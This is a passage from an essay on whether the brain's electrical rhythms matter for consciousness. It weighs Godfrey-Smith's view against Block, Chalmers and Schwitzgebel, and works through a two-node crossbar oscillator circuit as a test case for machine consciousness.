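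They then gave the older participants 25 minutes of stimulation tuned to each person's brain rhythms. NEJM Journal Watch reports that this restored synchrony typical of younger adults and improved working memory accuracy. Both effects lasted through the 50 minutes of observation that followed. In a later study from Reinhart's group, *Long-lasting, dissociable improvements in working memory and long-term memory in older adults* (2022), Grover, Wen and colleagues repeated the stimulation over four days and found that they could improve working memory and long-term memory separately.

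This is better evidence than the fly recordings that rhythms have an effect, because the researchers changed the rhythm and performance changed afterwards. It still isn't decisive, because the current acts on neurons and might improve memory partly by changing when they fire, whatever happens to the larger pattern. Results also differ between laboratories. Hou, Mao and Zhang (2025), who reviewed studies of healthy adults in *Effect of theta-transcranial alternating current stimulation on working memory performance*, note that the effects vary substantially.

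Memory is also distinct from consciousness, and the older participants were presumably just as conscious before the stimulation as after it. Nobody in these experiments switched an experience on or off by changing a rhythm. Anesthesia comes closer because it changes both rhythms and consciousness, but it also changes much else in the brain.

### Hum, flicker and chemistry

Many neuroscientists think brain rhythms are by-products. Oscillators that can influence one another, such as pendulum clocks, tend to synchronize. If individual neurons naturally oscillate a little, large-scale rhythms will appear whether or not they are useful. These rhythms might also speed up or slow down with whatever the brain is really doing. Godfrey-Smith says this view treats them like the hum of an old computer.

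If the human stimulation results hold up, they count against comparing brain rhythms to a computer's hum, because changing the hum doesn't improve the computer's memory. They count much less against the idea that rhythms manage brain activity without contributing to what anyone feels. A computer's clock and cooling fan play a similar supporting role. Interfering with either may make the computer perform worse, although neither contains any part of the document you are writing.

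It's hard to design an experiment that would rule out this management view. The ideal one would change a rhythm, leave every spike as it was, and check whether the person's experience had changed. But people report experiences by speaking or pressing buttons, which requires spikes, so if every spike stayed the same, the report would too.

The philosopher Ned Block raised another objection with Godfrey-Smith, whose published response is "Good question." Modern life exposes our brains to a lot of flickering light from sources such as electric lamps. If rhythms matter so much to consciousness, the flicker ought to disturb them and alter our experience in obvious ways.

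Part of an answer may be that brains don't passively copy flicker. *Competing visual flicker reveals attention-like rivalry in the fly brain* found that a fly's response to flickering light depended on its behavioral state, what it had seen before and how much the stimulus stood out. Mains-powered lamps also tend to flicker at 100 or 120 hertz, far above the beta range. Slower, stronger flicker does affect experience, and a strobe flashing about ten times a second can make people see moving patterns with their eyes closed. This doesn't settle the matter, since the patterns could come from how visual neurons respond to flashes, with the large-scale rhythm again just following.

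Block suggests that the continual conversion of signals between electrical and chemical form in a nervous system might matter for consciousness. An electrical pulse travels along a neuron and triggers the release of chemicals at a synapse, and these chemicals produce an electrical change in the next cell.

Godfrey-Smith thinks there may have been few workable alternatives to brains that mix electricity and chemistry. Drawing on work by Gáspár Jékely, he explains that a brain that only broadcast chemicals might be too slow for anything complicated. A brain with only direct electrical connections would be fast, but it might have difficulty rewiring itself through experience, which chemical synapses do well. He objects that this explains why brains use the mixture but not why the mixture should produce experience. He thinks large-scale dynamics offer a better explanation because they resemble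 the many-sided character of experience, though that resemblance is a matter of judgment.

Crossbar chips also repeatedly convert signals, but between analog and digital forms that are both electrical. Ions move in some kinds of resistive memory during programming, but reading the device leaves them in place, so an accelerator has no counterpart to Block's cycle during operation.

### What an engineer would have to build

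Godfrey-Smith does not list what a machine would need, but his picture of the brain, if correct, implies several requirements. The machine would need a physical state that carries the effects of the past forward. Its activity would have to continue without input, as spontaneous activity does in brains. Its units would have to influence one another in both directions, and patterns spanning the whole system would have to act back on individual units, as rhythms do on spikes. Input would have to modify activity already under way, whereas in an accelerator it starts the activity.

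Godfrey-Smith would also require that the sizes and shapes of the parts affect how the machine maintains its rhythms, and that the nodes of its signaling network have something resembling cell membranes. He thinks such a machine might not be fully alive, but would be more like a living brain than present computers are. He knows of no existing hardware like this.

A digital chip already meets some of these requirements. A GPU's clock is an electrical rhythm that reaches the whole chip, continues when there is no data to process, and controls when every local circuit acts. But the data being processed has little influence on the clock, whereas spikes help shape a brain's rhythms. The exception is heat, because a GPU with too much work slows its clock to cool down, but this influence is very crude. Requirements for large-scale dynamics therefore have to include the effect of local activity on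 the global rhythm, or every computer with a clock would come close to meeting them.

### Two capacitors and a loop

An open-loop crossbar needs surprisingly few additions to produce a rhythm. Put a capacitor on each output, pass its voltage through an amplifier, and connect the amplifier's output back to the matching input of the grid. The voltages then follow

C dv/dt = −gv + Gφ(v) + I

The list of capacitor voltages is v, C is the capacitance of each capacitor, and g is the conductance through which each capacitor leaks. G is the crossbar's table of conductances, and I is any current from outside. The function φ describes the amplifiers, which pass small voltages unchanged but level off at a limit for large ones. The equation assumes that a circuit copies each column's current onto that column's capacitor, since otherwise the crossbar's own devices would add to the leak.

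With a single capacitor, this circuit can't oscillate under constant input. Whether the voltage rises or falls depends only on its present value, so it can't rise through 0.1 volts at one moment and fall through 0.1 volts at another. It either settles or climbs to its limit and stays there. Oscillation needs at least two state variables, which the niobium-oxide oscillators had.

Two capacitors aren't always enough, however. The physicist John Hopfield analyzed networks of this kind in 1984 and showed that they settle if the connections are symmetric, meaning that node 1 affects node 2 exactly as strongly, and with the same sign, as node 2 affects node 1. Writing xᵢ = φ(vᵢ) for the amplifier outputs, he defined a quantity that works like the height of a ball on a hilly surface:

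E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ xᵢ xⱼ + g Σᵢ ∫₀^{xᵢ} φ⁻¹(s) ds − Σᵢ Iᵢ xᵢ

If G is symmetric and the input is constant, the circuit equation gives

dE/dt = −C Σᵢ φ′(vᵢ) (dvᵢ/dt)²

The squares can't be negative, and neither can the slope φ′, because the amplifiers' output never falls when their input rises. So E can only decrease or stay constant. To sustain a rhythm, the network would have to return to its starting state, and therefore to its starting value of E. It can't, because E would have fallen along the way and can't rise again, so the network comes to rest.

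Take a leak of g = 5 µS and this symmetric table, also in microsiemens:

G = [[6, 10], [10, 6]]

Each node pushes the other toward its own sign. If both start slightly positive, they drive each other up to the limit, and if both start slightly negative, they drive each other down. The circuit has two resting states and stays in whichever it reaches, so it can store one bit.

Now change the sign of one connection:

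G = [[6, −10], [10, 6]]

Node 1 still pushes node 2 in its own direction, but node 2 now pushes node 1 the opposite way. When node 1 is high, node 2 rises and brings node 1 down. The low node 1 then pulls node 2 down, which lets node 1 rise again. Wildlife populations can cycle in a similar way, when more rabbits lead to more foxes and more foxes lead to fewer rabbits.

Whether the cycle lasts depends on the leak. In general, with G = [[a, −b], [b, a]] and voltages small enough for φ(v) to equal v, the eigenvalues of the circuit equation are

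λ = (a − g ± ib)/C

The imaginary part sets the frequency, b/(2πC). If a is less than g, each voltage swing is smaller than the last. If a exceeds g, the feedback more than replaces what leaks away, and the oscillation grows until the amplifiers limit it.

For b = 10 µS and C = 1 picofarad, the frequency is about 1.6 megahertz, so a cycle takes about 0.63 microseconds. With a = 6 µS and g = 5 µS, the swings grow by a factor of about 1.9 per cycle. Thermal noise is enough to start the oscillation. On a capacitor of this size, the noise is about 0.06 millivolts, and the oscillation would grow from there to 0.1 volts in roughly 7 microseconds. As the amplifiers level off, they weaken the feedback, and the frequency drops to about 1.3 megahertz, though it stays near 1.6 megahertz if a is only just above g.

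The grid itself is still ordinary. It needs eight devices, two for each weight as in the earlier worked example, and it could multiply matrices if the loop were disconnected.

### A rhythm with nobody home

The table compares this oscillator with an open-loop crossbar on Godfrey-Smith's demands and the requirements that follow from his view.

| Requirement | Open-loop crossbar | Two-node oscillator |
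|---|---|---|
| State that carries the past forward | In its voltages, for about a nanosecond | Yes |
| Activity without input | No | Yes |
| Influence in both directions | Almost none | Yes |
| System-wide pattern that acts on each unit | No | Hardly, with only two units |
| Input that modifies ongoing activity | No | Yes |
| Rhythm that depends on sizes and shapes | No rhythm | On the size of the capacitors |
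| Nodes with something like membranes | No | A leaky capacitor, at most |

The oscillator does fairly well. A brief pulse of current can advance it by a tenth of a cycle, and it stays that far ahead until noise obscures the shift. This gives it a memory and shows how input can modify ongoing activity.

The circuit is plainly not a mind. It has about ten important components, and many radios contain something similar. If meeting most of these requirements were enough for consciousness, engineers would have been making conscious circuits for a century. Dynamics can therefore be at most a necessary condition. Godfrey-Smith would agree, since he also requires the properties that go with a point of view, and this circuit neither senses nor acts. He thinks robots with good senses come closer to having these properties, and the question for them is then what their control systems are made of.

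More nodes would help with the weakest rows of the table. In a two-node circuit, the large-scale pattern is just the interaction between the nodes, while Godfrey-Smith wants the pattern and the interaction to be partly distinct. Suppose 1,000 nodes return their currents to ground through the same 10-ohm metal strip, and each contributes an alternating current of 1 microamp. If the nodes oscillate in step, the currents add up to 1 milliamp and the strip's voltage swings by 10 millivolts. If their timing is random, most of the current cancels and the swing is only about 0.3 millivolts. That voltage affects every node connected to the strip, so each node's behavior depends on how synchronized the group is.

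Making the strip longer and thinner would increase its resistance, so the group would affect its members more strongly. The strip's shape would also determine which nodes affect one another most. Accelerator designers work to keep this kind of coupling out of their chips, but an engineer who took Godfrey-Smith's view seriously would try to include some of it.

The circuit also oscillates much faster than a brain does. To oscillate at 25 hertz with the same conductances, it would need capacitors about 64,000 times as large, which is impractical for a chip with many nodes. The alternative is to reduce the conductances by the same factor, and neuromorphic designers in Carver Mead's tradition already use very small currents for similar reasons. Nobody knows whether the absolute speed matters, or only the relative speeds of different processes.

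Benitez, Pennartz and Senn are more optimistic about such hardware in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*. They argue that the differences between biological and artificial brains are not fundamental and are vanishing as neuromorphic engineering improves. In their thought experiment, a neuromorphic chip is implanted in a patient and learns to work with the surrounding neurons. Engineers train many such chips in many people, for more and more functions, and eventually assemble a complete artificial brain. If every part could contribute to a patient's conscious experience, they see no reason why the whole couldn't be conscious.

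The progress that Benitez and colleagues describe is mostly in analog neurons, spikes and connections that learn. These belong to the cell-to-cell part of Godfrey-Smith's account. A chip that exchanged the right spikes with its neighbors could still contribute nothing to the diffuse rhythms around it, and as chips replaced more of the tissue, less would remain to produce those rhythms. Benitez and colleagues could answer that engineers should copy the rhythms as well, and Godfrey-Smith does not object to that in principle.

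### Would a simulation do as well?

A laptop can solve the oscillator's equation. Like the earlier program for the leaky capacitor, it stores the two voltages as numbers and updates them in small steps, one per nanosecond of simulated time, or about 628 per cycle. With a and g both at 5 µS, small oscillations should neither grow nor shrink, but the simplest method makes them grow by about 3% per cycle. In a real circuit, one percent too much conductance in the devices for a has the same effect, so the dispute isn't about accuracy.

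Godfrey-Smith holds that a computer can represent a rhythm without having one. Two voltages rise and fall in the oscillator, while the laptop's transistors switch at its clock rate and the rise and fall exists only in what the stored numbers represent. He thinks the relevant properties have to be realized in the machine, "not just modeled".

A functionalist can reply that the laptop does realize what matters. *A Non-equilibrium Thermodynamic Framework Of Consciousness* (Ganesh, 2020) quotes David Chalmers, who defines a functional organization by its number of components, the possible states of each, and how each state depends on earlier ones. Any physical system that divides into components with those states and dependencies has that organization. The laptop has two memory locations, and the next number in each depends on the present numbers in both. If memory locations can count as components,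 the simulation has the same organization as the circuit.

Godfrey-Smith answers that no two different machines have exactly the same organization, because functional similarity comes in degrees. You can describe what a system does coarsely or finely, and a fine enough description includes the exact timing of events. A replacement neuron that responds a millisecond late therefore functions slightly differently from the original. He uses this against the argument that you could replace a brain's neurons one by one with artificial parts and leave experience unchanged, since small differences would build up and experience might change with them.

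Chalmers has replied that brains are noisy, so an artificial part only has to stay within the range of responses the original might have given. This seems right for the two-node oscillator, since a copy that stayed within 0.06 millivolts of the ideal voltages would deviate from them about as much as the circuit itself does. Godfrey-Smith thinks brains are different because neurons change as they work and don't respond to the same stimulus in the same way twice. The effects of those changes accumulate, so comparing single responses misses most of them. This shows that an exact copy is unlikely, but it doesn't show that the differences matter for consciousness, and Godfrey-Smith acknowledges this.

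Ganesh proposes a compromise called constrained functionalism, in which only some physical realizations of the right function are conscious. Ganesh takes the constraint from thermodynamics. An advocate of rhythms could adopt the same general position with a different constraint, but would have to justify it with more than the fact that brains have rhythms.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes this demand in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026). He distinguishes two kinds of biological naturalists. Some think consciousness requires a broad ability that computers will never match. Others think computers could match every such ability and still not be conscious. He tentatively places Godfrey-Smith in the first group, and replies to that group that digital machines are fast enough to approximate analog and parallel processes well. Anyone who disagrees has to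 identify something necessary for consciousness and then show that ordinary computers can't achieve it.

With rhythms, it's difficult to show both that consciousness needs something and that software lacks it. It's easy to see why a mind would need what rhythms accomplish, such as coordinating distant areas or selecting an object for attention, but software can do these things too. A laptop running a simulation clearly lacks the physical rhythm, but it's much harder to show that consciousness needs it.

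Someone who insists on the physical rhythm also moves towards Schwitzgebel's other group, and he has two arguments against them. One is that if intelligent aliens have evolved many times in different materials, it would be a strange coincidence if only creatures built like us were conscious. Godfrey-Smith can partly accept this, because he doesn't think consciousness requires carbon, and alien brains might have rhythms of their own. But the evidence from flies and octopuses doesn't show that they would, since all animals with nervous systems are related and may have inherited the tendency to oscillate.

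Schwitzgebel's other argument is that consciousness should have some psychological effect. If two systems learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well, but only the one with physical rhythms is conscious, then consciousness makes no difference to those abilities. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but he puts the burden of proof on whoever asserts it. Godfrey-Smith could answer that the two systems do differ in what they do, since one of them oscillates, and he denies that biological naturalism is about systems that do exactly the same things. But oscillating isn't the broad, psychological kind of difference Schwitzgebel asks for.

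The line between a modeled rhythm and a physical one is also less sharp than it appears. If the laptop is connected to a DAC and the program runs fast enough, a real voltage will rise and fall 1.6 million times a second. Like the computer's hum, that voltage has no effect on the program. But if an ADC measures the voltage and the program calculates each step from that measurement instead of from a stored number, the voltage becomes part of the loop, and disturbing it changes the steps that follow. The machine then has a physical rhythm that its digital processor helps to sustain, and anyone who thinks such rhythms matter has to decide whether this one counts.
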